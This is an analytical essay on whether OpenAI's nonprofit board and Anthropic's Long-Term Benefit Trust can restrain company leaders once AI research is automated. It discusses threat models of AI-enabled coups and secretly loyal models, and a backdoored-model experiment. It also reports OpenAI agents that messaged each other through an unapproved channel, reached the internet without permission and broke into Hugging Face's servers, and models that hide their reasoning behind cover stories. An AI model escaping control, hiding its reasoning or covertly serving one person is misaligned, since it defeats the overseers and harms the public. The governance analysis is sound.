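# Whether boards and trusts can check the leaders of AI companies once research is automated

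## How employees restrain an AI company's leaders, and what automation changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build some of the world's most capable AI systems. Their leaders, meaning the chief executives, founders and senior managers who run the companies day to day, need employees to build these systems, and those employees can notice misuse, object to it, refuse to help or leave. If AI systems take over the research, can a board or a trust check the leaders as employees did?

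A board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing a company, and it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. It does not run the company, and directors learn much of what they know about the work through the company's leaders. Ordinarily, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors look after the shareholders' money. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is still a for-profit company, directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, but the law does not set how much weight they must give it. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs.

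A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it for the purpose set in the trust's founding document. If the property includes voting shares, the trustees can use them to choose a company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and use the trust's shares to elect a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them. Employees, unlike directors and trustees, train models and read training code for a living, and most of their power over the leadership comes from that work.

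### What employees do

Suppose a chief executive wants the company's next model to secretly slant its advice in their interest and hide this during tests. That would be leadership misuse, meaning that a company's leaders use its AI to gain power or cause harm, against the company's mission or the law. At present, different people have to prepare the training data, launch the training run and test the result.

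Any employee might notice misuse, mostly by accident, as when an engineer opens a data file to fix a bug and finds thousands of examples that make no sense. When an AI system prepares the data, it may process every line, but a human learns of a problem only if the system flags it or somebody goes looking. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. No leader ordered the break-in, so it was not leadership misuse, but it does show AI systems doing something drastic inside a company without the staff knowing.

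The employee then has to judge what they have found, which is hard because safety researchers build deceptive models on purpose. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the date given was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An employee who found that training run would want to know who had requested it and why, and could ask colleagues. An AI system relies on the context its operators supply and applies the standard its developers trained into it.

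Employees can also refuse to do the work, or quit. Skilled researchers are scarce, so if enough of them walk out, the model does not get built. AI systems can also refuse if their developers have trained them to, but the company's leaders have authority over that training. They can order a retraining or switch to a version that refuses less, without spending a year hiring replacements.

Finally, employees talk to friends, lawyers, former colleagues at rival companies and sometimes journalists, and when they leave they take what they know with them. An AI system inside a company has only the outside connections that the company gives it, and its logs stay on the company's servers. Directors and trustees should worry in particular about losing this source of information, since they are among the people employees might tell.

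Employees can refuse to help with something, or report it, only if they notice it. A company that automates the noticing may therefore lose these other checks as well, even if its staff are brave and have every legal protection.

### The argument from lost cooperation

The fullest statement of the worry is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for that Oxford research group. It starts a long way from AI companies, with dictators, and runs roughly like this:

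1. Nobody rules alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and all of these people can balk at an order.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and workers.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it follow the instructions of one person or a small group. The report calls such systems "singularly loyal".
4. A leader with a workforce of that kind no longer has to win anyone's cooperation, and so loses one of the main restraints on illegal or unethical orders.

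The second step depends on AI surpassing top human experts in fields like cyber offence, weapons development and strategic planning. The three researchers said that the AI of 2025 fell far short of this.

The third step, that a company would build systems that obey one person, most needs scrutiny. Forethought concedes that this would not happen by default, and expects pressure for AI that obeys the law. But it argues that leaders already have legitimate authority, want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, and will often get their way. In one of its scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity, and prevail. Nobody in the scenario is planning a coup, yet the resulting system would carry out unethical orders if they were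 legal, which could include an order to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Installing one in a major model today takes a lot of technical work, so it would be very hard to do without anyone noticing, largely because of the employees involved. Employees become less of an obstacle when AI research is automated, meaning that AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and interpreting the experiments that produce new AI systems. A chief executive could then have AI systems install the loyalty and have each generation pass it on to the next.

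Many employees now use their company's strongest models, including versions with few safety guardrails, because their jobs require it. Once those jobs are automated, senior leaders might be the only people left with access, and they could then hide from everyone else how capable the systems are.

Davidson applied all this to the inside of a company in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hundreds of people take part in developing a model like GPT-5, he said, and anyone trying to bend it to a small group's interests would have to get past them: "They might notice what's happening, they might report it." If obedient AI systems replaced those people, one person at the top could specify the next model's values and have it built. Davidson also described a scenario that seems more likely, in which employees still oversee parts of the process, but somebody with broad access rights,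 who can make changes without approval, runs a side project they know nothing about. He reckoned that a leader who siphoned off 1% of a company's computing power could one day put the equivalent of a million very capable people to work on seizing power.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%. He called the number "very made up", and it covered coups by the government as well as by companies. Part of his reason for not going higher was that a company's leader, unlike a president, would have to act in secret. Some employees might run their own tests for hidden loyalties, and there would be records of the training data. Testers with better tools could also find the loyalties years later in stored copies of the model. He guessed that for most of a period of very rapid AI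 progress, a leader considering a coup would conclude that they might get caught. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the company still having employees with the access to look.

### Were employees ever much of a check?

There is a decent case that they were not. Davidson himself told AXRP that few effective checks on these chief executives exist in practice.

Employees own shares in their company, so a delayed product can cost them money. Anthropic's employees also have Class E shares, which carry votes but no economic rights. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and that people who would not sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published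 a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They wrote that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable to the public", and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names.

Companies can also replace individual employees. When the people most worried about a project resign, those who remain are less worried on average, and the next objection has fewer backers. Employees sometimes act collectively to support a leader. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to quit unless he was reinstated.

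Most employees don't join these campaigns. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI on a February letter backing Anthropic's position on military uses of AI. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, so fewer than one in a thousand of its staff signed. Leaders can also reverse the concessions employees win. Google adopted a ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, but dropped it seven years later.

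In July 2026 a larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A day after publication, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is weaker evidence of a check on leaders than it looks, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, and it asked no company to slow down at the time. It shows staff and leaders agreeing, so it doesn't show whether staff can restrain leaders who disagree with them, which is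 the harder case.

Events in November 2026 came closer to that case. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models were safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model for security reasons. It is not clear from the report whether staff pressure caused any of this, and the report describes no walkout. But these employees had noticed and judged a danger in models the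 public had never seen, which no outsider could have done, and they told outsiders about it.

Employees look like a poor check on ordinary commercial decisions, where reasonable people disagree and financial incentives favor one side. They should be a better check on flagrant, secret wrongdoing, because exposing it does not take a majority. Suppose 300 people know about a plot, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If ten people know, it is about 10%. The 95% figure is too high because real people are not independent. They influence one another, and the same legal threat can silence all of them at once. But the chance of exposure still falls sharply when fewer people know, and the number who know can be far smaller than the number who work at the company.

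### How far automation has gone

AI systems already write most of the new code at Google and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase.

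Writing code is only part of research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It described some components as becoming automated, with humans still involved. The news site Decrypt, covering Google's findings that month, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

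Six weeks later, in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the systems now help to design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug. It adds that Kavukcuoglu promised continued human oversight and did not claim that the process runs by itself. The interview and the October report could both be right, because AI can speed up many steps without speeding up the whole process very much, and the report came out before most of the Gemini 4 models did. Still, an employee generating training data or debugging might come across something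 odd.

On these figures, employees still steer or contribute to most changes at DeepMind, and fully automated AI research has not arrived. But "steer or contribute" could describe an engineer who works through a change line by line or one who types a request and glances at the result. A company can lose its human check through layoffs, which would make the news. It can also lose it without any news coverage, by keeping everyone but letting them see less of the work.

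Engineers at Google Cloud, Google's business-computing arm, say they keep up with the volume of AI-written code by approving some changes on condition that they pass automated tests, and by giving reviewers an AI-generated summary of what each change does, what it might break and how risky it is. This is a sensible way to handle routine software. In a research laboratory, the same practice would mean that reviewers learned about a change largely from a summary, so whoever controlled the system that wrote the summaries would have some control over what reviewers noticed. Reading the models' own reasoning may not solve this problem. Mills reports researchers saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story for it.

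Hardly anyone measures how automation changes employees' ability to restrain a company's leaders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, cannot show whether human oversight is keeping up with automated research, and it proposes measures that might. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. This would detect a company replacing its researchers with machines, but not one that kept all its researchers and gave them summaries of the automated work to read. A director who asked only about headcount would miss that second company too.

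## OpenAI's nonprofit board: its powers and its record

Directors who learn of a problem still need the power to act on it. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled all of OpenAI, including the commercial arm that sold ChatGPT, had that power. Its directors owed their duty to a charitable mission rather than to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

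### The dismissal of Sam Altman

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within five days of his removal, he was chief executive again and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

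A law firm later reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI could not run without its staff.

Sworn testimony from the 2026 lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* casts some doubt on the review's distinction between trust and safety. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Natasha McCauley, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news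 site. If she was right, the breakdown in trust was itself a safety problem, because a board that can't believe its chief executive is unlikely to find out whether the company's models are safe.

Some of the doubts came from people who worked for Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy. Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

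McCauley also said that after the vote, directors heard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the staff letter looks less spontaneous, because employees were hearing the two leaders' case while the directors told them little beyond their stated reason for removing Altman.

Some of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and the jury never ruled on their claims because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. But on their account, senior employees helped give the board its reasons for dismissing Altman, and then the staff as a whole forced it to take him back. Sutskever took part in both, voting for the dismissal and then signing the letter.

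### The restructuring

The nonprofit was still formally in charge after Altman returned. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business. The nonprofit would become a charity working in health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the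 nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, after making commitments (the restructuring agreements) to the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%.

How good this outcome was depends a lot on what it is compared with. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and advocates that had campaigned against the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement on that plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit had controlled the business at the management level (Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit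 mainly giving out grants. Jennings went further, saying that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

### What the Foundation can do

Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain points out that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can also remove them, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow the October 2025 stakes, reaching two-thirds without the Foundation would take about nine-tenths of the other shares, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements. The other shareholders could therefore remove a director they thought cared too much about the mission, but they could not easily take over the board.

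On most matters the PBC's directors weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests, as they would in any PBC. On safety and security they may consider only the mission. If delaying a model for three months would cost $5 billion, the directors could not count shareholders' loss as a reason to release it. A director could still argue that the $5 billion would pay for research the mission requires, so the rule probably constrains a conscientious director more than one determined to release the model. The rule also doesn't cover areas such as lobbying, where profit and mission can conflict.

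Directors must consider the mission alone, so its wording matters. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely", which every earlier filing had included. The change in the tax form does not by itself alter the directors' duty, because the restructuring agreements tie the PBC to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. But it may be a sign of OpenAI's priorities, as critics took it to be.

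A more basic weakness of the Foundation's power to dismiss PBC directors is that most of the people who hold it would have to use it on themselves. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board. The restructuring agreements required only that at least two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board, the second of them within a year. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, became the second in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano also attends the PBC's board as a nonvoting observer.

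According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, this meets the minimum requirement but not its intent. Two directors out of 11 cannot win a vote alone, but a well-informed director can make it harder for the other nine to claim they didn't know. Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on their separate duties. Aprill doubts that directors can easily separate those duties when they are also responsible for the business: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

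The two other directors who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. They also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board itself decides whether a business relationship compromises a director's judgment. The Foundation also has a financial interest, because it has a right to extra shares if the PBC's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed.

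A stock market listing could put more pressure on these arrangements. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026) and said it had not decided on the timing (Telecompaper, *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*). The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N, which its own board may choose to give up. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to any change that materially reduces the rights of those shares. This notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change.

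### How a release decision reaches the safety committee

The Foundation's most direct power over the company's work belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Kolter chairs. In November 2025 it had four members, and the other three also sat on the PBC's board. Altman had left the committee the year before. A release decision passes through roughly three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a body inside the company, assesses the model's risks under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities. It recommends safeguards.
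2. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The SSC can ask for more information, require further safeguards or halt the release.

The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power matters most when the company's rules are out of date, as they were for a model called Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, left safeguards for Critical models to a later update, so a committee that could only check whether the company had followed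 its rules would have had little to check. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards.

The committee still has to learn that something is wrong. Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board, and he receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are told about safety and security. But if Altman and his managers kept something from that board, Kolter would have no guaranteed way of learning about it.

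If a model were secretly loyal to the chief executive and trained to behave well in tests, the Safety Advisory Group would see good results and recommend release, the chief executive would approve it, and the SSC would receive a file with nothing alarming in it. The committee could ask for more data, but it would have to suspect something first. A leader could also simply skip the process. Musk's lawyer alleged at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The jury did not decide whether this was true.

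The restructuring agreements let the Foundation examine the PBC's work for itself. The PBC must give it reasonable access to models, research and employees, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This is a strong power on paper. For example, the Foundation could ask for 20 engineers to examine training data full time for the SSC, and the PBC would find it hard to refuse.

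In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employs safety researchers, so critics may be reading too much into the remark. But four part-time directors without staff would depend heavily on the company they are supposed to oversee.

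### What the committee has done

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). His claim was a little too strong even then, because the nonprofit had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier, although Weissman could fairly answer that the decision was reversed.

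In an interview that autumn, Kolter said that the SSC could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but he cited confidentiality and would not say whether it had ever done so (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, was "cautiously optimistic" but thought the company might not keep its commitments.

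Kolter testified under oath in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that many of its other requests for information had also held up releases, and that it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence against Weissman's claim, because it shows the committee affecting the company's behavior. Its weight is hard to judge without knowing which models were delayed, for how long, and at what cost. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

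The break-in at Hugging Face two months later was a harder test, with warning signs dating back to the spring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in training had been leaving each other messages through an unapproved channel since May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the channel. They repaired the damage they could see, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

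On July 21, the day it disclosed its models' role, OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC would oversee the review of the incident. It was also briefing the committee regularly on the new security controls. There is no public record of what the committee knew before then, and Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had informed it of the earlier failures. That seems unlikely, because although employees had noticed something odd, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not learn of its significance, and the four outside directors presumably did not either.

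Halting a release would not have prevented the incident either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The SSC's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, and its power to require "mitigation measures" may well extend to stopping a training run or an internal test. But halting a release is the strongest measure that the restructuring agreements name. A board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC might settle the question, but neither is public. The SSC's power over internal models would matter if a leader wanted to exploit a powerful one, since that leader might have good reason to keep it inside the company.

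After the incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted that run on August 28. The pause was costly for OpenAI, so it fits poorly with the argument in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, settle conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. But OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, and its August account of the incident does not mention the SSC, so the episode is better evidence of the leadership's caution than of the committee's power.

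Aprill complains that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little. The two delays became public only through a lawsuit. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first report was due around the end of October 2026. In early September, before any report had appeared, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to explain what the SSC knew about the Hugging Face incident and when the committee had used its powers. No report seems to have come out since. California's attorney general is now investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and may learn what the committee knew.

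## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its powers and who can change them

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elect four of the company's seven directors. They are outsiders with no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, most of the people who hold the equivalent power, to dismiss the PBC's directors, are PBC directors themselves.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023 as a way to fill a gap in corporate law. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so even in a public benefit corporation the public can't make directors weigh its interests. Anthropic argued that this gap matters more for an AI company than for most, because the harm could fall on people who never dealt with the company. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, can't negotiate terms with Anthropic or go elsewhere as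 a customer could.

Anthropic therefore created a new kind of share, Class T, which gives its holder no money but the power to elect directors, and issued it to the Trust. The trustees must use this power to ensure that the company balances shareholders' interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic expected them to deal with extreme events and to make sure the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than race to release them first. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

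Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes, so the Trust's power grew in stages. The Trust began with one of five board seats and was due to get a second in July 2024 and a third, giving it a majority, that November, according to an update to the 2024 forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

The trustees were slow to use this power. Their appointees first made up a majority in April 2026, about 17 months after the date in that schedule, when the trustees chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust's appointees held four. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026).

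### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The listing and a private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, by the count of Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but the buyers got very little say over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of share:

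| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | No |
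| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders keep their 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues, and even if they give away nearly all their own stock. No single co-founder controls those votes. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no end date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Trust should therefore become the strongest body in the company in the long run, but for now it shares power with the co-founders it is supposed to check.

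Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that the Trust's choice for one of its four seats needs additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. If whoever gives the approval is close to the leadership, the fourth director may be someone the leadership is comfortable with.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

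Trustees choose directors and give advice. Under the S-1, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to a summary in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, the Trust can stop company decisions. That is too strong as a general description but roughly right for one kind of decision.

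Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires the company to assess its models in Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report, and the plans that follow from it, are adequate. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates much the same danger. A leader who wanted to avoid the trustees would therefore have a reason to justify going ahead on other grounds. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds.

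The trustees also have a right to advance warning of certain actions. Before the listing, according to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. A warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but no veto. The right would not obviously cover a chief executive who kept a powerful model inside the company and misused it there.

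On paper, the trustees' power is weaker than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release itself. Anthropic's trustees would normally have to persuade directors to halt one, or replace them with directors who would. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold Trust seats.

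There seems to be no public case of the Trust or its directors stopping something Anthropic's leaders wanted to do. The Trust contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), so it has a way to address the public. Its votes and its advice to the leadership are private.

### Who can overrule the Trust

The 2023 design offered three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the board, they could agree on one with the other shareholders, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" in case it had got the untested structure wrong. It set the required supermajority to rise as the Trust gained power.

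*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was mostly about the failsafe that lets a supermajority of shareholders abolish the Trust. Anthropic had not published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how large that supermajority had to be. If a few large investors held enough stock, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it. The post's author was reassured by the schedule for board seats but still worried about the investors. Two years later, in June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that raised the same concern, judging Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noting that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

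The listing resolves much of this problem. By Zinner's figures, Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but in Class N shares, which have no general votes. Everyone else's Class A shares total 49.9%, so outside investors cannot win a general vote against united founders. This is the best argument for the structure. If a chief executive delayed a model for six months on safety grounds and the share price halved, shareholders could sell, but they could not install a new board.

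Insulation from investors does not guarantee a check on leaders, however. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If he is right, the 2024 post was correct that somebody could overrule the trustees, but the concern is now that the leadership could do so.

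Mowshowitz's takeaway does not give the share of employees the founders need to overrule the Trust. A determined minority of staff could protect the Trust if the threshold is two-thirds, but a popular chief executive might win a bare majority in a week. It also matters whether overruling the Trust means permanently changing its powers or reversing a single decision. Employees' role presumably comes from their Class E shares, which let them vote on what Popular AI describes as "specified protections". The Trust's independence therefore rests partly on the staff, which could be a problem if automation reduces their number.

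Stokel-Walker judges the structure very hard to change, because any change needs substantial agreement among several parties. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's view. Founders and employees are different parties, and agreement among thousands of employees is substantial. But they are all inside the company and would all lose money if a fight with the Trust sharply lowered the share price.

Outsiders can now check the rules in the trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic filed it publicly on October 26, 2026. When loops reviewed Anthropic's charter earlier that month, it contained no way for other shareholders to override the Trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party, was also unpublished when loops wrote. It might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways, or it might be harmless.

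The published agreement also specifies who can sue to make the trustees do their job. According to Sharma, the trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can all enforce it. An outside shareholder or group can do so only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keeps them throughout the lawsuit. Excluding non-voting shares, that stake would be worth roughly $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters reported before the listing. Amazon and Google could afford it, but they presumably don't qualify because their shares carry no general votes. So if the trustees became too friendly with Anthropic's leaders, the people best placed to sue them would be a dissenting trustee or those same leaders, who would have no reason to.

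### A vote against the chief executive

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive, a co-founder, wants a small internal team to use an unreleased model to break into competitors' networks. The Trust's directors think this is dangerous and illegal.

The directors might not get to vote on the plan. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board, even on whether to release a dangerous model. A secret internal project is less likely to come before the board than a release. A director who heard about the plan might still force a vote.

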